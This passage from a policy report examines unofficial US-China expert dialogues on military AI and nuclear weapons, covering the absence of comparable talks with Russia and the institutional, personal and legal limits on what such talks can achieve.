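### Talks with retired officers, and with Russians

Other contacts have been smaller. A CNAS author spoke several times over six months with retired Chinese military leaders about AI accidents and reported that neither side trusted the other on the subject (CNAS, 2022). Retired officers know more than professors about how an army would use a weapon, and serving officers may listen to them. But those who retired years ago may never have worked with the systems now in service.

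There appears to be no sustained public dialogue on military AI between American and Russian experts. This gap matters because Russia has made no public pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests that China and the United States encourage Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle that Biden and Xi endorsed. Unofficial talks could first clarify what Russian experts think the principle would require. Pugwash, which met in Hiroshima in November 2025, has brought Russian and American scientists together during worse crises.

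Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a University of Pennsylvania project to identify measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept and that could survive a change of government in Washington. The project assumes that agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on most other issues in either field.

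### What the talks cannot do

Schneider said at the public event that nobody in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue can speak directly for either country's armed forces. This limits the Chinese side more, because the Pentagon has published policies that an American professor can explain, while Schneider said the group was still waiting for comparable public documents from China. A Chinese academic may have no way of knowing the army's rules, and could not safely reveal them if she knew them.

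The experts' reports also have to reach the right office. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. Baptista and Chen point out that in Washington, responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. A Chinese participant therefore has a clearer place to send a report than an American does, but the department that receives it may have little influence over the army.

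Taking part carries personal risks. In December 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat working for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, and held him for more than a thousand days. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, which could include much ordinary research on military AI. Meeting in a third country protects the Americans better than the Chinese, who have to go home. The Americans also face legal risks, because under US export rules explaining controlled military technology to a foreigner can count as exporting it. Both groups therefore have reason to avoid the technical details that a useful agreement would need.

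Governments have obstructed visitors before. The Reagan administration restricted where Soviet seismologists could travel when they came to the United States for their half of the 1986 project.

Critics also worry that talking can replace acting. Both armies have adopted AI quickly since 2019, and there is no public sign that the dialogue delayed any weapon. It would be unfair to blame the experts, because they could not stop a purchase and their governments were barely discussing military AI in those years. The criticism is stronger if officials cite unofficial talks as proof of progress while avoiding talks of their own. Sullivan says there is "no substitute" for direct contact between governments, and the experts themselves have tried to prepare for it.

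Secrecy makes the influence of these dialogues harder to judge. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have published essays, glossaries and proposals, but no minutes, and their summary reports to governments are not public. Other dialogues have been more open, such as the Track 2 talks on the digital economy, including AI and semiconductors, run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), released after the eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025, contains joint recommendations and a list of the delegates, although the discussions were off the record. Experts on military AI have more reason to be discreet, but they could still publish what they agreed and when they told their governments. Historians could then test their claims of influence against the official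 archives.
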